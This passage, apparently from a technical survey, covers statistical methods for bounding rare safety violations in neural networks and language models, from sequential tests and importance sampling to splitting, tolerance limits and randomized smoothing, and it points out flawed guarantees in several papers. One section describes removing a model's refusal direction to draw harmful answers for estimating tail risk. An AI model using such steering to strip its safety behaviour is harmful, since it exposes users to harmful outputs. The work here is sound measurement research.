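where Xᵢ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The gambler chooses each λᵢ before seeing Xᵢ and may never bet more than the capital. If p really is m, the game is fair, and Ville's inequality says that the capital ever reaches 1/δ with probability of at most δ. The confidence sequence consists of all values of m against which the gambler has not yet reached 1/δ. Looking more often costs nothing, because Ville's inequality already covers every moment of the game.

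The zero-failure bound is the version of this strategy in which the gambler bets all the capital on each trial being clean. Each clean trial then multiplies the capital by 1/(1 − m), and a violation reduces it to zero. The capital reaches 20 when (1 − m)ⁿ falls to 0.05, which is the zero-failure formula. A tester may therefore check the results after every trial and stop at any time with the usual zero-failure bound, provided the first violation ends the attempt. The construction behind the earlier figure of 23,600 clean trials needs more trials because it lets the tester continue after a violation.

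Wald's test is more cautious than betting everything on each trial. With p₀ = 0.001 and p₁ = 0.0001, its likelihood ratio Λ is the capital of a gambler who bets about 90% of it on each trial being clean, so a violation leaves a tenth. Reaching 20 takes 3,327 clean trials instead of 2,995, but Λ can still reach 20 after a violation.

The best stake depends on p, which is unknown. The most successful methods in Kueffner and colleagues' comparison replace Wald's fixed p₁ with an estimate from the earlier trials. Asiaee adjusts the stakes similarly and reports that a test then needs 10 to 30 times fewer trials than with Hoeffding-type sequences. But Asiaee's rule keeps λ between −1/2 and 1/2, which is too narrow a range for rare violations. The gambler then needs at least 5,993 clean trials to show that p is below 0.001, twice as many as with the largest possible stakes.

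Kueffner and colleagues report that their methods need 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous state of the art. They compared each method with whichever method did best on each model. Their corrected version of the 2019 tool needed 50 times as many samples as the best method, and their strongest single method needed 1.3 times as many, so the two differ by a factor of about 38. Much of this difference is not due to confidence sequences. The older procedure needs only 5.9 times as many samples as the best method if it uses Clopper-Pearson intervals and a better division of δ.

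### Two earlier schemes for neural networks

Before these methods reached the testing of neural networks, two groups built sequential schemes from ordinary bounds. PROVERO, a 2020 tool by Baluta and colleagues, decides whether p is below a limit by running a series of small tests. Each test checks whether p lies below one level or above a higher one. The first tests use levels far apart and need few samples. If they are inconclusive, the tool halves the gap and tries again, until the gap shrinks to the margin the tester chose. The number of tests has a known maximum, so the tool divides δ equally among them, and the union bound keeps the total error within δ.

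In the earlier example, the limit is 0.1, the margin is 0.001, δ is 0.01 and the true p is 0.3. The tool first draws 152 samples to test whether p could be near zero and 37 to test whether it could be near one. About one time in five, those 37 samples contain enough violations for the tool to reject the network at once. Otherwise it draws 2,110 samples to compare 0.05 with 0.1, and 96 to compare 0.101 with 0.55. The 96 samples are enough to reject the network about five times in six. When they are not, the next round uses another 10,600. By this calculation the average is about 3,400 samples, fewer than the 4,246 the paper gives. Nearly all the samples go to checking whether p is below the limit, when it is actually above it.

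Baluta and colleagues ran PROVERO on 33 classifiers of handwritten digits and 5 large image classifiers, using nearly 37,000 combinations of picture and amount of random distortion. On the digit classifiers, with a limit of 0.0001 and a margin of 0.001, the tool used 80,424 samples on average, 687 times fewer than the baseline's 55 million. On the large classifiers, it used 74 times fewer than the baseline. Hoeffding's inequality requires 9.2 million samples, about 114 times as many as PROVERO used on the digit classifiers and 12 times as many as it used on the large ones.

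Wald's test would have needed far fewer samples. It can separate a failure rate of 0.0001 from one of 0.0011, with 1% error on each side, after 4,593 trials without a failure. PROVERO draws new samples for every small test instead of reusing the old ones. The median image took 83,121 samples, the total for all the tests when none of the early ones succeeds.

PROVERO also uses the false bound on overestimates described earlier. One setting for the large classifiers had a limit of 0.001, a margin of 0.001 and δ = 0.01. According to the published algorithm, the first test then draws 16 or 17 samples and rejects the network if any is a violation. A network with p = 0.001 should pass at least 99% of the time, but this first test alone rejects it about 1.6% of the time. The mistake makes PROVERO too strict rather than too lenient, because it passes networks using a different bound, which is correct.

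The other scheme is for Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of fixed values. In *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019) drew a random set of weights for each trial, then used either formal verification or a known attack to check whether some small change to a given picture would alter the resulting network's answer. Each trial took a lot of computation, so they wanted as few as possible.

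They aimed to estimate the probability p of a violation to within 0.075, with at most a 7.5% chance of a larger error. Hoeffding's inequality, which they call the Chernoff bound, requires 292 trials whatever p is. Massart's bound requires fewer when p is near 0 or 1, but the number depends on p, which is unknown. Following a 2018 method by Jegourel and colleagues, they therefore computed a 95% interval for p after every trial and found the largest number of trials that Massart's bound would require for any value in that interval. They stopped once they had run that many. At most 171 trials are needed when the interval lies entirely below 0.1, and at most 181 when it lies entirely above 0.9.

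The scheme sets aside 5% of its error budget for the interval and 2.5% for Massart's bound, but it reuses the same 5% after every trial, so the stated guarantee does not follow from the argument given. Kueffner and colleagues found the same mistake in other tools. The practical risk is small, because the test never exceeds 292 trials and Massart's bound is loose. With Clopper-Pearson intervals, for instance, a run without violations stops after 94 trials. Its estimate of zero is off by more than 0.075 only if p is above 0.075, and such a network has less than a 0.1% chance of completing 94 trials without a violation. A confidence sequence would make the guarantee sound, but its wider intervals would reverse some of the reduction in trials that Cardelli and colleagues achieved.

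## Failures too rare to find by plain sampling

Stopping a test early saves trials, but plain sampling still takes about 1/p trials to find one violation, where p is the probability of a violation. Rare-event methods spend more of the trials where violations are likely. Some draw from a different distribution and correct for the change, and others approach the violations in stages. Both can estimate probabilities far too small for plain sampling to measure, but few of those estimates come with a guarantee like that of a Clopper-Pearson bound.

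### Importance sampling

Let f(x) be the probability of input x under the input distribution, and let h(x) be 1 if x leads to a violation and 0 if not, so that p = Σ f(x)h(x). The tester draws inputs from another distribution g, the proposal, and gives each one the weight w(x) = f(x)/g(x). An input that is 100 times as common under the proposal as it should be has a weight of 1/100. The estimate is

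p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(Xᵢ)h(Xᵢ).

To see that it is unbiased, take the mean of a single term when X comes from g:

E[w(X)h(X)] = Σ g(x) × (f(x)/g(x)) × h(x) = Σ f(x)h(x) = p.

The average of n such terms has the same mean for any n. The proof requires g(x) to be above zero for every violating input that can occur under f, because the sum omits any input where g(x) is zero.

For the variance, the mean of w²h under g is Σ f(x)w(x)h(x). This equals p times w̄, the average weight of a violation when violations occur in their natural proportions. Hence

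Var(p̂) = p(w̄ − p)/n.

In plain sampling every weight is 1, which gives back p(1 − p)/n. A good proposal makes w̄ small. It cannot be smaller than p, because a variance is never negative, and it equals p when

g(x) = f(x)h(x)/p.

This ideal proposal draws only violations, in their natural proportions. Every draw has weight p, so a single draw gives the exact answer. But its formula contains the unknown p, and sampling from the proposal requires knowing which inputs are violations, so practical methods can only approximate it.

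Suppose that low sun dazzles a driving controller's camera on one input in 10,000, and that the controller breaks its rule on 10% of those inputs and on no others. Then p = 0.00001, and 10,000 plain trials have a 90% chance of finding no violations. If the tester instead draws half of the inputs from the dazzled ones, each dazzled input has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. About 500 of the 10,000 trials are then violations, and the estimate is 500 × 0.0002/10,000 = 0.00001. Its relative error is 4.4%, which plain sampling would need about 53 million trials to match.

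Now suppose that the controller also fails on 90% of flooded roads, which make up another one input in 10,000, and that the tester does not know this. The true p is then 0.0001. Flooded roads come up only in the half of the proposal that the tester did not tune, so they are half as common in the test as in reality. The expected number of flood violations in 10,000 trials is 0.45, so 64% of tests have none. Those tests give an estimate of about 0.00001, a tenth of the true p, with an estimated relative error of 4%. If one flood violation does turn up, it has a weight of 2, and the estimate jumps to about 0.00021. Over many tests the estimates average to the true p, but most of them are far too low.

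Concentrating harder on the known failure makes the result look better and be worse:

| Share of dazzled inputs in the proposal | Tests that miss every flood violation | Relative error such a test would report | True relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 4.4% | 134% |
| 99% | 99% | 3.0% | about 950% |

Plain sampling with 10,000 trials has a true relative error of 100%, so both proposals are worse than no proposal at all.

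### Steering a language model towards harmful answers

For a language model, importance sampling can estimate the per-prompt violation probability q(x) by sampling answers instead of inputs. A tester with access to the weights can compute the probability of any answer, token by token (a token is a word or part of one), under both the original model and the proposal.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) first measures how much a test with one answer per prompt misses. A judge model scored answers to 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, with no tricks to get around safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most probable next token, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% produced at least one. For Olmo-3-7B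 the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of the increase may come from switching to random sampling rather than from the number of answers. Judge errors could also contribute, since a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would by itself mark 63% of the requests.

The proposal is a steered copy of the same model. Angell and colleagues averaged the model's activations over 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones. The difference between the averages is a direction associated with refusing, and they removed part of it while the copy wrote its answer. To keep the copy close to the original, they mixed the steered probabilities with the original ones at each token and stopped steering after a set number of tokens. They searched on a tenth of the requests for the settings that brought the proposal closest to the ideal one.

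Most importance sampling estimates from 1,000 answers per request agreed with plain sampling estimates from 10,000. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. They also tested two milder faults, flattery and invented facts, on 20 leading questions each. The gain was larger for flattery, which was the rarer of the two.

These comparisons leave out every request for which 10,000 plain answers contained nothing harmful, so they provide little evidence about the rarest cases. Plain sampling is imprecise even for the rarest failures it finds: one harmful answer in 10,000 gives a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.0000025 to 0.00056. For one request, the paper estimates Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer at 5 × 10⁻¹², and for a harmless-looking rewording of the same request at 0.0015. Plain sampling supported the high estimates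 for such rewordings, but nothing supports the low ones. An estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² means that the original model would almost never write the harmful answers in the sample. It may have other harmful answers that the steered copy seldom writes, as with the flooded roads. Even if 10,000 plain answers contained nothing harmful, they would only put an upper bound of 0.0003 on the probability. The paper gives no confidence intervals for its own estimates.

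*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) reports a miss of this kind. Liu and colleagues had a small model write children's stories and estimated how often a story would be toxic. Angell and colleagues' importance sampling method came within 3% of the reference value of 0.000044. Liu and colleagues then lowered the toxicity threshold, so that milder stories also counted as violations, and reused the same samples. The reference value rose to 0.00029, but the importance sampling estimate rose only to 0.00012, 58% too low. The proposal had been tuned to the most toxic stories and rarely produced the milder ones.

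### Multilevel splitting

Importance sampling needs a good guess about where the violations are. Multilevel splitting, which Kahn and Harris described in 1951 for particles passing through matter, needs a score that rises as the network gets closer to a violation. The function s(x) that Webb and colleagues use to write a rule is such a score, with a violation wherever s(x) ≥ 0. Choose levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0. An input that reaches one level has also reached all the lower ones, so

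p = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

If p is 10⁻¹⁰, ten factors of 0.1 will do, and 0.1 is easy to estimate.

The tester draws N inputs from the input distribution and sets L₁ so that the top-scoring tenth reach it. The tester then discards the rest and copies the survivors until there are N inputs again. Exact copies add no information, so a Markov chain moves each input. Each step proposes a small random change to the input, runs the network, and rejects the change if the score falls below L₁. A further accept-or-reject rule keeps the inputs in the same relative proportions as in the input distribution. After enough steps, the N inputs resemble a fresh sample of all inputs that score at least L₁, and the tester sets L₂ in the same way.

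If the samples at each stage were independent, the squared relative error of the final estimate would be roughly the sum of the squared relative errors of the factors. A factor of 0.1 contributes 0.9/(0.1N) = 9/N, so ten factors with N = 10,000 give a relative error of √0.009, or 9.5%. Plain sampling would need about 1.1 trillion trials for the same precision at p = 10⁻¹⁰. If the chains take 1,000 steps per input, each of the nine stages after the first requires 10 million runs of the network, for a total of 90 million.

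Webb and colleagues used these settings to study the collision-prediction network, in an early and perhaps the first application of splitting to neural networks. A typical run took about 3 seconds, while drawing ten billion plain samples took 3 minutes. Thirty repeated runs for each rule gave nearly identical estimates, which matched those from plain sampling wherever plain sampling had found enough violations to compare. On an image classifier with about two million weights, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes to produce an estimate that took an hour with plain sampling.

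In theory, the method is unbiased if the chains sample perfectly and the score varies continuously, and keeping a larger share of the inputs at each stage reduces the variance. In practice, Webb and colleagues found that keeping a quarter or a half of the inputs instead of a tenth biased the estimates, especially for the rarest violations. Keeping more inputs requires more stages, and errors from imperfect sampling can build up across them. Longer chains helped, and images with more pixels needed longer chains.

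If no input breaks the rule, the levels rise slowly but never reach zero, so the algorithm stops when its running estimate falls below a chosen floor and returns zero. As with adversarial search, a positive result proves that a violating input exists, but a result of zero doesn't rule one out. In an experiment on a classifier trained to resist small changes to its images, Webb and colleagues set the floor at e⁻²⁵⁰, about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. No independent test could confirm a probability near that floor, but the estimates were useful for comparing stages of training. For example, they showed that resistance to changes three times as large as those used in training began to decline after about 20 passes through the data.

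Splitting can also miss a failure mode. Suppose a cluster of violating inputs makes up one input in a million, and the inputs around it have low scores. The first 10,000 draws will probably miss the cluster, and every later stage moves towards higher scores, away from it. The final estimate then includes only the violations that splitting can reach through inputs with rising scores.

### Splitting with access only to answers

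Small random changes are harder to define for text than for pictures. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) makes the changes to a list of 200 numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution. A fixed map turns each list into a string of 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a small "surrogate" model. The paper's tool, RARETRAP, sends the string to the model under test and scores the answer, so the tester needs no access to weights or token probabilities. One score is the length of the answer, with a violation at 20,000 tokens, and another measures repetition. RARETRAP keeps 100 of the 1,000 prompts in each stage.

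With one surrogate, the estimated probability of an overlong answer ranged from 0.0013 to 1 across ten open-weight models. It was 0.013 for GPT-5.4 and 0.0003 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, both at high reasoning settings. These figures apply to strings of tokens that need not make sense, and Eshra and colleagues say they do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use. Replacing the surrogate changed some estimates more than fiftyfold, because it changes the prompt distribution.

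The paper's abstract mentions estimates from as few as 200 runs, which come from the 16 of 40 cases where violations were common enough for plain sampling. For GPT-5.4, the tool used 1,900 runs, in which plain sampling would have found about 25 violations, so splitting gained little. For Claude, it used 3,700 runs, in which plain sampling would have found about one. Splitting would have a relative error of about 17% there if the samples were independent, and somewhat more with real chains, whose samples are correlated.

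Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with plain sampling in four configurations, and each time RARETRAP's average over five runs fell inside plain sampling's 95% interval. They claim no accuracy for probabilities much smaller than the ones they tested. They also point out that several samples may tie exactly at a level, because answer lengths are whole numbers and different points can produce the same prompt. More than a tenth of the samples then pass, but the formula still multiplies by 0.1.

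### Weighted ensembles

Liu and colleagues propose a method, taken from physical simulation, that generates more continuations of partial answers that seem likely to end in a violation and fewer of the rest. It does this without changing the model or running Markov chains. The method starts with N empty answers, each with a weight of 1/N, and the original model extends all of them by a few tokens. The tester then sorts the partial answers into bins by how likely they seem to end in a violation, and resamples so that every bin has about the same number.

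If a bin with total weight W is to have m members, each new member copies parent i with probability wᵢ/W and receives the weight W/m. The expected weight passed on to copies of parent i is

m × (wᵢ/W) × (W/m) = wᵢ.

Resampling therefore leaves the expected weight of every partial answer unchanged. Since all the text comes from the original model, the expected total weight of the violating answers at the end equals the per-prompt violation probability, for any N and any choice of bins. Poorly chosen bins make the estimate less precise but do not bias it. For the same reason, the samples remain usable if the definition of a violation changes. In the toxic-story experiment, the weighted ensembles stayed within 15% of the reference after the threshold changed, and most versions stayed within 3%.

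The gain in precision was modest. For one story opening, the reference probability was 0.0000124, based on about 13 violations in a million plain samples. With 14,336 samples per run, the best version averaged 0.0000129 over 40 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.00002. Plain sampling of that size has a standard deviation of 0.000029, so it would need about twice as many samples to be as precise. Angell and colleagues' method, with a standard deviation of 0.000037, did worse than plain sampling by this measure. Plain sampling would have returned zero in 84% of runs, however, compared with about 3% for the best weighted ensemble. The close match between the 40-run average and the reference value is partly luck, since their standard errors are about 25% and 28%.

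Liu and colleagues prove that the error approaches a normal distribution as N grows without limit, but this result does not bound the error for any finite N.

### Why the standard bounds no longer apply

Clopper-Pearson bounds don't apply to importance sampling, because its results are weighted and the bounds need plain counts from independent trials. Hoeffding's inequality applies only if the weighted scores have a known limit. A violation that the proposal almost never draws can have a very large weight, and if it isn't drawn, it can't be detected from the results. A normal-approximation error bar is calculated only from the weights in the sample, so it can be too small. This is why the error reported for the dazzled-camera test was only 4%.

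The tester can limit the weights by drawing each whole input from the original distribution with probability α, and from the tuned one otherwise. No weight then exceeds 1/α, and Hoeffding's inequality holds with its margin multiplied by 1/α. For α = 1/2 and 10,000 trials, the margin is 0.024, which is far too large to be useful when p is 0.00001. Angell and colleagues instead mix the two distributions at each token. This limits the ratio for one token to 1/α, but an answer's weight is the product of these ratios, so it could be as high as a million with α = 1/2 and 20 steered tokens.

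Splitting breaks the binomial assumptions in other ways. The 10,000 inputs at a late stage descend from 1,000 survivors, and if the chains are short, many are still similar to one another. They carry less information than 10,000 independent trials, so a binomial interval would be too narrow. Adaptive levels also leave no random count to put into the Clopper-Pearson formula, because the tester places each level so that a tenth of the samples reach it. The position of the level varies by chance instead.

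If the levels were fixed in advance and the draws from the conditional distributions were independent and exact, the tester could compute an upper bound for each of the K factors at error probability δ/K and multiply the bounds. For ten factors of 0.1 with 10,000 samples each, the resulting 95% upper bound would be about 2.2 times the estimate. But the Markov chains draw only approximately from the inputs above a high level, so they don't meet the requirement for exact draws.

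Weighted ensembles allow a valid but loose bound. The weights in one run add up to 1, so the run's estimate lies between 0 and 1, and the tester can treat the estimates from independent runs as independent scores. The Chernoff bound then applies with the number of runs as n. After 40 runs with estimates near zero, the 95% upper bound is about 0.07.

No choice of proposal removes this difficulty. The weights f/g average 1 under the proposal g. The inputs with the highest weights, up to a total probability of 3/n under g, therefore have an average weight of at least 1, so their total probability under f is at least 3/n. If the network failed on exactly those inputs, a test of n draws would miss them all about 5% of the time. A 95% upper bound that must hold for every network therefore cannot, in effect, improve on the rule of three. A tighter bound requires an assumption about where violations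 can occur, for example that they resemble the known ones or can be anticipated from the score.

Lower bounds on p are easier to obtain than upper bounds. By Markov's inequality, an unbiased estimate that is never negative exceeds 20 times its mean at most 5% of the time. One twentieth of the estimate is therefore a 95% lower confidence bound on p, for any n and however uneven the weights. This holds for weighted ensembles, and for importance sampling if the tester fixes the proposal before drawing the samples. It does not hold for splitting with imperfect chains, because those estimates may be biased upwards.

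### How to score an estimator

Without a guarantee, a method can only be checked by trying it on problems with known answers. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) show that which method ranks best depends on how the comparison penalises errors. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and asked how often a particular token would be the most probable next one after a random string of tokens. The true probabilities lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and the reference values came from about 4.3 billion random inputs.

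Earlier comparisons used penalties that are infinite or undefined when an estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu replace them with

∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−a) dt, taken from the true value p to the estimate.

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite at zero, and a sets the relative penalties for overestimates and underestimates. An estimate ten times too low receives about the same penalty as one ten times too high when a = 1.5, and nearly five times the penalty when a = 2.

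Importance sampling over input strings often found no violations for the rarest tokens and so gave an estimate of zero. A method called QLD avoids zeros by splitting the model's internal activations into two parts and recombining them as though they were independent. Its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's method applies multilevel splitting to the activations. Its estimates were closer to the true values on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. Under the balanced penalty, it scored better than QLD on two of the three models and tied on the third. Under the penalty with a = 2, QLD scored better.

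Safety tests have good reason to penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, but an estimator that usually errs high does not give an upper bound, because there is no limit on how far below the truth it may fall in a new case. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as estimation, not certification. It samples from a fitted model of the activations, and some of the sampled activations may not correspond to any real text. Their smallest reference values are also imprecise, since a probability of 10⁻⁹ is based on about four violations.

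### A lower bound with no chance of error

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compute a lower bound that involves no confidence level at all. A model's probability of giving a particular answer is the product of its token probabilities, which a tester with access to them can calculate exactly. Different complete answers exclude each other. If y₁, y₂, …, yₘ are distinct answers to the prompt x and all of them are violations, then

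q(x) ≥ P(y₁ | x) + P(y₂ | x) + … + P(yₘ | x).

The inequality holds no matter how the tester found the answers, so a search can use any heuristic. Nazeri and colleagues treat the possible answers as a tree that branches at every token. Their algorithm repeatedly extends the partial answer that best combines high probability with internal activations similar to those of harmful answers.

The search also stops extending an answer once the judge flags its beginning, and counts the whole probability of that beginning without listing its continuations. A flagged beginning with a probability of 0.001 therefore adds 0.001 to the bound. This works only if the judge never withdraws a flag as the answer continues. A list of forbidden words always meets this condition, and most of the experiments used one. A judge that assesses meaning may not, because an answer can start out helpful and end by refusing.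 If the judge can withdraw a flag, the tester can count only complete answers.

The experiments covered four requests about dangerous or illegal activities, at several sampling settings, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens for each. The lower bounds ranged from zero to 0.0000013. Plain sampling with the same budget found no violations, so its Clopper-Pearson lower limits were all zero.

That comparison is less impressive than it looks, because 1,000 tokens allow very few complete answers. In one experiment the upper limits were about 0.26, which is the limit for 12 answers with no violations (1 − 0.025^(1/12) = 0.26). By the same calculation, the intervals in that experiment seem to rest on 11 to 13 answers, and those in the other three on roughly 29 to 95. So few answers are very unlikely to reveal a violation with a probability of one in a million.

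A lower bound on the probability of failure can refute a safety claim but cannot support one. The largest lower bound in the paper would disprove a claim that the model gives a violating answer to that request less than once in a million times. At the other extreme, one setting had a lower bound of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and an upper limit from plain sampling of 0.26, and the true probability could lie anywhere between them.

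Subtracting the total probability of known harmless answers from 1 would give a guaranteed upper bound on the failure probability. This bound is of little practical use because a model can word a harmless answer in an enormous number of ways. Even if a single stock refusal had a probability of 0.9, the bound would still be 0.1. Lowering it to 0.001 would require listing harmless answers with a total probability of 0.999.

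## What a probability bound says about the worst input

A tiny upper bound on p does not rule out violating inputs. The experiment by Webb and colleagues showed that a network can have them even when billions of random samples contain none. An attacker doesn't draw inputs at random and may find one in seconds.

The gap between random and worst-case inputs is largest when inputs have many dimensions. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, and the change uᵢ to each pixel is scaled so that the largest changes allowed are −1 and 1. Suppose also that the classifier's score for the correct label falls by u₁ + … + u₇₈₄, and the label flips once this sum reaches 200. An attacker can flip the label by raising every pixel by 0.26, about a quarter of the largest change allowed.

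Uniformly random changes mostly cancel out. Their sum has mean 0 and standard deviation √(784/3), or 16.2, so the 200 needed to flip the label is more than 12 standard deviations away. By Chernoff's argument, the probability of reaching 200 is below e^(−3 × 200²/(2 × 784)), which is less than 10⁻³³. No feasible number of plain samples would reveal this weakness. If the threshold shrank in proportion to the number of pixels, random changes would flip the label about 8% of the time with 10 pixels and about 4 times in a million with 100 pixels.

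### Wilks tolerance limits

Some methods sample the size of an output instead of counting violations, and use the extremes of the sample as limits. Samuel Wilks worked out in 1942 what such limits guarantee. Let M be the largest of n independent draws from a continuous distribution, and let m be the value that a fraction R of the distribution lies below. M is below m only if all n draws are, which has probability Rⁿ. At least a fraction R of future draws therefore lie below M with confidence 1 − Rⁿ, and confidence of 1 − δ requires

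n ≥ ln δ / ln R.

This is the zero-failure formula, where a violation is a value larger than M and the bound on its probability is 1 − R. For R = 95% and 95% confidence, n is 59.

The figure of 59 draws applies to only one extreme, either the smallest or the largest value. With n draws, the range from the smallest to the largest covers less than a fraction R of the distribution with probability nRⁿ⁻¹ − (n − 1)Rⁿ. For R = 0.95, keeping this probability below 5% takes 93 draws. With 59 draws, the confidence that the range covers at least 95% of the distribution is only 80%.

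A tolerance limit also does not bound how far the remaining inputs exceed it. In the example with 784 pixels, the largest sum among 350,000 random changes is typically about 75. Nearly all future random changes will have a smaller sum, but an attacker can choose a change with a sum of 784.

### Mapping safe regions

In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues use tolerance limits to map where a network obeys its rule. Their tool, ε-ProVe, expresses the rule as a single output that is negative when the network violates it. The tool draws 3,500 random inputs from the box of allowed inputs. It marks the box safe if every output is zero or more, and unsafe if every output is negative. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and tests each half the same way, down to a minimum size.

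The guarantee is that, with 99.9% confidence, violations fill at most 0.5% of each box marked safe. The published proof counts only the boxes that the tool returns, although every box tested could falsely pass. With 3,500 samples per box, this omission makes little difference. A box with more than 0.5% violations passes with a probability of at most 2.4 in 10⁸, so the 99.9% confidence level still holds for about 40,000 tests.

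On a small network with two inputs, ε-ProVe marked 78.5% of the domain safe in 0.4 seconds, while an exact count took almost four hours and gave 79.1%. The paper also tests networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for crewless aircraft whose networks have five inputs and 300 neurons each. For one of them, the tool marked 97.47% of the domain safe in 27 seconds. Of a million plain samples, 99.25% were safe, so about 0.75% of the inputs were violations. The guarantee allows violations to fill 0.5% of the marked area, so that area could contain nearly two thirds of all the violations.

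The map helps find where violations are concentrated, for example to guide retraining, but a box marked safe may still contain violations. In two test cases ε-ProVe marked the entire domain safe, but proving that those domains contained no violation required a formal verifier.

### Sampled ranges inside a network

Many formal verifiers use linear relaxation. For each neuron, the verifier computes a range containing every value the neuron can take for the allowed inputs. Within that range, it replaces the neuron's nonlinear response with straight lines above and below it, then combines the lines into bounds on the network's output. The ranges are usually wider than the true ones, and the excess builds up from layer to layer until the verifier can't determine whether any allowed input makes the network fail.

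*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) introduces PT-LiRPA, which replaces the guaranteed range of each neuron's values with a sampled one. It runs up to 350,000 random inputs through the network and records the smallest and largest value at each neuron. In a toy network whose true minimum output is −33.0, the standard verifier CROWN gives a lower bound of −42, while using sampled ranges gives −34.4.

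The gains on larger networks look substantial. PT-LiRPA certified image classifiers against changes up to 3.6 times as large as CROWN could. Of 24 image problems from a verification competition, a leading formal verifier proved 15 safe, found violations in 3 and ran out of time on 6. The version with sampled ranges reported those 6 as safe and took less than a third of the time. The paper states a confidence of at least 99% for these answers and gives two arguments for combining the ranges of many neurons.

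The first argument uses Wilks limits. If each of m ranges misses at most (1 − R)/m of the inputs, then at least a fraction R of the inputs lie inside all of them. This step is valid, although the paper uses the formula for one extreme when it needs the formula for two. But for 1,000 neurons, R = 99.9% and 99% confidence, the paper's formula requires 11.5 million samples per neuron. The sampled ranges are also far weaker evidence about p than a plain test of the outputs. With 350,000 samples and both extremes counted, R is only about 96%. If a tester ran the same 350,000 inputs, checked only the outputs and saw no violation, they could say with 99% confidence that p is below 0.0013%.

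The second argument aims to cover every input. Extreme value theory estimates how far the true minimum lies below the smallest sample, based on the spacing of the lowest values. Marzari and colleagues lower each minimum by

(Y₂ − Y₁) / ((1 − η)^(−a) − 1),

and raise each maximum similarly. Y₁ and Y₂ are the two smallest values, η is the allowed error probability for one end of one range, and a describes how quickly inputs thin out near the minimum. There are 2m ends, so the union bound gives a total confidence of 1 − 2mη.

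The union bound is valid here, but the paper applies it to a formula with the wrong exponent. If the share of inputs within t of the minimum L shrinks like tᵃ, then ((Y₁ − L)/(Y₂ − L))ᵃ is approximately uniform between 0 and 1. Solving for L gives an exponent of −1/a, where the paper has −a. For small η, the correct adjustment is about a² times the paper's.

A larger problem is that a total confidence of 99% for 1,000 neurons needs η = 0.000005, while the adjustments reported in the paper use η = 0.01. At that value, the total confidence is zero for any network with 50 neurons or more. The reported adjustments average about 8% to 10% of the smallest observed value, but the adjustment is roughly proportional to 1/η, so at the required η it would be about 2,000 times larger. Ranges that wide would be useless, and it is hard to see how the paper's tight certificates could have used them. The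 verifier also divides hard problems into subregions and takes new samples in each one, without counting these extra chances of error.

The theory also cannot detect a tail that the samples never reach. In the example with 784 pixels, the sampled sums form a bell curve that ends near 75, and their spacing gives no indication that the sum can reach 784.

PT-LiRPA's answers may still be right more often than the theory can show. On one network small enough to solve exactly, its bounds contained the true range of all ten outputs, and on the competition problems its totals were consistent with the formal verifier's wherever that verifier finished. There is no independent answer to check against for the problems it newly declared safe. If the argument were sound, "verified with 99% confidence" would mean that at most 1% of repeated runs wrongly declare a region free of violations. As it stands,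 the phrase means that an attack found no violation and that bounds based on sampled ranges did not allow one.

### Randomized smoothing

In one setting, random sampling does give a sound statement about the worst input, but only for a modified classifier. *Certified adversarial robustness via randomized smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes the method. This modified classifier, called the smoothed classifier, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate of its input and returns the label the original network is most likely to give the noisy input.

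Let P be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy of x its most likely label, A. An attacker moves x by a Euclidean distance r, and the noise moves with it. In the worst case, the inputs labelled A form the set that loses the most probability in the move, out of all sets that had probability P before it. The ratio of the new density to the old depends only on the coordinate in the direction of the move, and it increases along that direction. The worst set is therefore everything on the near side of a flat boundary at right angles to the move.

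For this set to have probability P before the move, the boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(P) from x, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. After the move the boundary is closer by r, and the set's probability is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(P) − r/σ).

This stays above one half as long as r < σΦ⁻¹(P). Within that radius, A keeps a majority regardless of the attack's direction or the network's internal structure.

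P is an unknown probability, but the tester can replace it with a Clopper-Pearson lower bound computed from n noisy copies. The number of copies then limits the radius. If all 100,000 copies receive label A, the lower bound at δ = 0.001 is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.999931, and the radius is 3.81σ. If all copies receive label A, a million copies give a radius of 4.35σ, and a radius of 5σ requires about 24 million. If only 99% of 100,000 copies receive label A, the radius is 2.3σ.

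Smoothing can detect the weakness that uniform sampling missed. In the example with 784 pixels, the nearest input with a different label is at a Euclidean distance of 200/√784, or 7.1. With σ = 1, all 100,000 noisy copies would almost certainly keep their label, and the certified radius would be 3.8. With σ = 2, about 18 copies would change label, and the radius would be 6.8, close to the true distance. The stronger noise produces enough label changes to estimate how often they occur, and the Gaussian distribution of the noise lets us convert that frequency into a distance.

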